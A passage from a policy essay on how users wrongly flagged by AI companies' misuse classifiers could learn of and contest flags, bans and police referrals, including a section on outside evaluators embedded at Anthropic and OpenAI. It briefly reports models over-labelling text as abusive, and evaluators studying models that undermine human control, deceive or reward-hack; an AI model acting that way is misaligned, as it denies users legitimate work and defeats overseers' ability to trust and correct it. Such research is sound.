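An abstract challenge is harder to apply to AI companies, because human rights law mostly binds states. European data protection and consumer law can partly replace it, but American users have much less to rely on.

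An oversight body can work too, if a law or contract lets it inspect the company's files and order corrections. It would rarely need to refuse to say whether the company had flagged someone, because most flags never lead to a police investigation.

### A remedy for each consequence

The table pairs each consequence with a proposed combination of remedies. On a fixed review date, somebody must either send the notice or justify waiting longer. In an independent check, an outsider reads the file and can order a correction. In a group challenge, an organisation disputes the company's rule on behalf of everyone the rule affects.

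| Consequence | Immediate notice | Delayed notice with a fixed review date | Independent check | Random audit | Group challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed flag | No | Yes, in a monthly list | No | Yes | Over how long the company keeps it |
| Stored score | No | Yes, in a monthly list | If the company refuses a correction | Yes | Over how long the company keeps it |
| Weaker answers | Yes | No | If users suspect a hidden measure | Yes | Over which subjects trigger it |
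| Ban | Yes | Only if a ban would warn a suspect | If an appeal fails | Yes | Over vague or very broad rules |
| Police referral | No | Yes, after 90 days | In every case | No, because someone checks every case | Over the criterion |
| Flag shared with another firm | Yes, unless it would spoil an investigation | Yes, if it would | If either firm refuses a correction | Yes, at both firms | Over the sharing agreement |

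When a flag is dismissed, the company could remove it from the account, which would be better than only sending a notice. If the company wants dismissed flags to help improve the classifier, it could keep some examples without linking them to the people who wrote them, though a long piece of fiction can still identify its author.

Stored scores are so numerous that few users would check them all, so random audits have to find most of the errors. A company might want a language model to do these audits. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of research, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe models that summarise evidence for reviewers, draft explanations for users and look for bias in past decisions. But they also cite a study in which two older models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, labelled too much text as abusive, which the study's researchers attributed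 to safety training. An auditor with the same tendency would approve many of the classifier's mistakes, so people should judge at least part of the sample.

Privacy groups might object to the audit because it lets another stranger read the conversation. If the auditor samples 1,000 of a million flags, this affects one flagged conversation in a thousand. That seems acceptable for finding out how often the other 999,000 flags are wrong, but the objection is also a reason to store less data.

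When a flag leads to weaker answers, users need to be told immediately, because they act on those answers. Some security specialists would object that telling users helps attackers, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk with Fable 5.

Group challenges suit these filters particularly well. Wrong flags cluster among people such as biologists, security testers and crime writers, many of whom already have professional associations. The law article *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for treating the groups that AI systems affect as rights-holders and recognising several forms of a group right to contest those systems. A writers' association could collect 50 refused scenes and show that a filter can't recognise fiction, which would be hard for one novelist to prove. Companies would probably object, sometimes rightly, that associations might use such cases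 to argue about policy.

An individual dispute can have a similar effect. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in government, points out that challenging one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. The dispute over the Samsung televisions may have helped other Codex users this way, since it led an OpenAI engineer to publicly acknowledge the wider problem.

A banned user should get an immediate notice that identifies the conversation, and an outside check if the company rejects the appeal. Providers would object to the cost. In the first half of 2026, about 356,000 appeals to Anthropic did not end in a reversal. If one in a hundred of those users asked for an outside check and each check took half an hour (both figures are invented), the work would occupy about two people for half a year, or about 20 people if one in ten asked. Anthropic could afford that, but a small provider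 might have to share a reviewer with others.

When a company refers a user to the police, someone outside the company should read the file within a week. This review should come after the referral because requiring approval first could delay an urgent warning. If each review took two hours (also an invented figure), one full-time reviewer could check all of OpenAI's referrals at their recent rate.

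After 90 days, the company would ask the police whether they still had a reason for secrecy. If they did, the oversight body would decide how much longer to wait. Police forces would object that a company's deadline shouldn't govern their investigation, and some might never reply. The oversight body would then have to decide from the file. It should keep the referral secret if the user might hurt someone on hearing about it. Otherwise, it could let the company notify the user by default, so that a referral didn't stay secret forever because the police hadn't replied.

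Sharing flags between companies is harder to judge. De Mello Barreto argues for central reporting because a user banned by one company can move to another company's model. This is a good reason to warn other developers about someone trying to make a pathogen. But mistaken flags would spread too. If five companies held a flag on the novelist, the flags might seem to confirm one another, even though all five came from one reviewer who misread her chapter.

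Cheon and colleagues use *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that judges whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. Under this theory, sharing information with a new recipient requires a new justification. A company that wants to share a flag should therefore have a person confirm it first, and should include the date of the flag and the name of the company that made it. If that company withdraws the flag, every company that received it should have to delete its copy. Security teams would object that human confirmation takes time, which may justify an exception for an attack in progress.

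### One chapter, two procedures

Suppose the novelist writes her stadium scene with Claude on 1 March 2027. A classifier flags it, and the next day a reviewer mistakes it for a plan and reports her to the police. The police check her name, find nothing and never contact her, and Anthropic doesn't ban her.

| Date | Present practice | Proposed combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Anthropic stores the flagged text and its score | The same |
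| 2 March 2027 | Anthropic reports her to the police | The same, and the oversight body gets the file |
| 9 March 2027 | Nothing | The oversight body finishes its first check |
| 31 May 2027 | Nothing | Anthropic tells her, unless the oversight body allows a delay |
| June 2027 | Nothing | She replies, and the oversight body decides whether to order a correction |
| March 2029 | The 2-year limit for the text ends | Anthropic has already deleted the text |
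| March 2034 | The 7-year limit for the score ends | Anthropic has already deleted the score |

Currently, Anthropic's reviewer makes the decision and the novelist probably never learns of it. If she lives in the EU, she could ask for her data, but she has no particular reason to. The police may keep their file after Anthropic has deleted everything.

Under the proposed combination, the first check on 9 March might clear her. The outside reviewer would see the whole conversation and might notice that she had asked Claude to make the dialogue funnier. If she were cleared, the oversight body would tell Anthropic and the police that the referral was a mistake, and she could get her notice early.

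But the outside reviewer could also misread the scene if nothing in the text shows that it is fiction. The notice on 31 May would then be her first chance to explain. She could send the manuscript, including earlier drafts that show the villain and the stadium. The oversight body could then order Anthropic to delete the flag and the score, lift any filters based on them, and send a correction to every agency it had contacted.

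The police would still decide what to do with their own file, unless the law gave the oversight body power over them too. The oversight body should ask the police who else had received her name, so that those recipients could get the correction.

If officers arrested her on 3 March, there would be no reason to wait until 31 May, because she would already know that the police suspected her. Her lawyer would need the complete conversation at once. Nobody could undo the arrest or a search of her home, and several strangers would already have read her unfinished chapter.

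The combination helps most in the version of the case where no officer comes to her door. The mistake would last about three months instead of seven years or more. A real attacker would gain little from the same procedure, because the oversight body could postpone the notice while the danger lasted.

### Who could open the files

In the EU, a data protection authority is the easiest candidate because it already has the power to see a company's records. But it may have thousands of other complaints to handle, so it could probably audit stored scores once a year but might not read every referral within a week. The United States has no federal authority with the same role.

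Dispute bodies certified under the Digital Services Act already handle individual cases, and they could handle disputed bans if the law made their decisions binding and extended their role beyond online platforms. But they act only when a user brings a dispute, so they can't review a hidden flag unless someone else tells the user about it first.

An ombudsman could combine both jobs. An AI ombudsman would need a duty to tell users as much as it safely could, so that they aren't left as uninformed as British bank customers. A law would have to require every large provider to take part, since companies with careless reviewers would be the least likely to volunteer.

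De Mello Barreto suggests two safeguards for any system in which the government requires AI companies to monitor users. Independent boards could review patterns of monitoring to prevent it from gradually widening, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. The right to sue would give companies a reason to be careful, but the novelist could use it only after learning about the referral. The boards or somebody else would also need to examine individual files.

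A contracted reviewer could begin within weeks, without waiting for a law. The company would choose the reviewer, set the terms and be able to end the contract, so a lot would depend on what the terms allowed the reviewer to do. AI companies have recently started letting outside evaluators work in their offices, which offers some evidence of how independent a contracted reviewer could be.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

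In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR assesses the risks of Anthropic's models and, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), shares evidence and conclusions "about the risks involved in building our models". Wrongly flagging a novelist is a risk to a user, which is a different kind of risk from those METR has been assessing, such as AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI.

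OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subject as "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". "Monitoring systems" could include the classifiers that flag users, but the published plans for two of the groups concern model behaviour.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month, six-person project to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). Neither plan includes reading flagged users' conversations to check whether the flags were right.

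The terms are still a useful template. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and controls the wording of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

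That committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's executives can't keep the findings from it. But a flagged user would want someone outside OpenAI to make the final decision, and the committee, although it oversees the company, isn't separate from it as a court or ombudsman would be.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

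Access to employees would matter a great deal to a reviewer of user flags. The file might show that an employee confirmed the novelist's flag in 40 seconds, but the reviewer might learn only by talking to that employee that a manager had asked for 60 decisions an hour. The employee would be unlikely to volunteer this if the company had to join the discussion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilot because it is voluntary, but finds that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. Both judgments are fair. The problem for users is that a company that sets up a review voluntarily can later narrow it or let it end.

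#### What redactions can and can't show

METR's work at Anthropic shows how redaction can affect a report. The terms of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The team behind the next report had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material.

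METR was not necessarily more independent in the earlier review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own risk report, so they saw less that the company might want to hide. A reviewer with more access will often face more redactions. Readers need to know whether the reviewer could see everything relevant and could say openly when a redaction weakened the published evidence. Apollo Research and Transluce have both secured some right to explain their limits in public.

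A report on user flags should need fewer redactions. The reviewer would have to protect users' identities and some details of how the classifier works. But a sentence such as "52 of the 1,000 violence flags we read were wrong" would reveal neither and wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, so a company would have trouble justifying redacting that number.

METR's arrangement could therefore be a starting point for auditing flags, with several changes. The auditor, not the company, would choose the sample. It would be free to publish error rates, speak privately to the staff who review flags and take unresolved disputes to a regulator. It would also need the power to order corrections in the files it read. Model evaluators can publish a risk assessment without that power, but an auditor without it could find the novelist's false flag and be unable to have it corrected.

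### Proposals for contesting AI decisions

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban observed that American proposals mostly tried to improve AI systems as a whole, often before anyone used them. They argued that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that people should get a fair procedure before or after an authority acts against them.

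They also distinguished several ways to write such a right, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui) summarises. A *contestation rule* sets out details in advance, such as who must send a notice and how long a person has to complain. A *contestation standard* establishes only that people may contest a decision, and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it. The right can also be purely procedural or include *substantive* grounds on which the person is entitled to win.

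Hidden flags need a detailed rule, because a law that said only that users could contest flags would let the company decide when, or whether, to tell them. A rule could require the company to send users a monthly list of their stored flags and reply to challenges within 30 days. The novelist would also need a substantive ground, such as a right to have a flag deleted if it didn't meet the company's published criterion. Otherwise, the company could follow the whole procedure and still keep the flag because its classifier had produced a high score.

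A detailed rule can go out of date because monitoring changes quickly. An earlier law that listed the measures then in use might have covered bans and warnings but missed the hidden weakening of answers. Legislators could avoid this by requiring notice of any lasting record or restriction a company attaches to a user for suspected misuse, whatever the company calls it.

Hirsbrunner and colleagues also describe a sequence that other researchers have proposed for contestable AI. The system makes a decision, the person learns about it and that they can contest it, the person gets an explanation, and an objection starts a review. If the user is never told about a flag, the sequence stops after the decision.

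Early proposals for misuse monitoring paid little attention to the people it might wrongly flag. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) suggested that providers look for suspicious patterns in how customers used their models. Its main example was facial recognition. A customer who analysed many different faces might be watching a population, and one who repeatedly searched for the same face might be tracking somebody. Providers could also compare customers and examine those who behaved unusually.

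Javadi and colleagues acknowledged that such patterns often only suggest misuse, but they did not propose telling customers about a flag or letting them dispute it. They used "accountable" mainly to mean that customers should answer for what they did with the provider's models. A later poster by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, listed how long to keep records among the questions a provider should consider, with "temporary" and "permanent" as the options. Anthropic's seven-year limit for scores falls between the two.

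In their 2020 paper, Javadi and colleagues also thought that providers might prefer to "play dumb", because European law at the time protected some services from liability for content they didn't know was illegal. De Mello Barreto has a similar worry about laws that require companies to report misuse but not to look for it. Any new duty could have this problem, including a duty to notify flagged users, which a company might avoid by monitoring less or by no longer calling its records flags. Defining the duty by what the company stores or does would help with relabeling, but not with a company that stopped monitoring.

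Another proposal would push companies towards more referrals. Cheon and colleagues describe Lior's (2026) argument that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn people whom a user threatens. Lior models this duty on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a California court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. But a therapist usually knows the patient and can ask what a violent remark meant. An AI company's reviewer may have only the text, and would know that the company could be sued for ignoring a real threat. If legislators create such a duty, they should also require the company to tell the user once the danger has passed, so that a harmless novelist can try to show that the reviewer was wrong.
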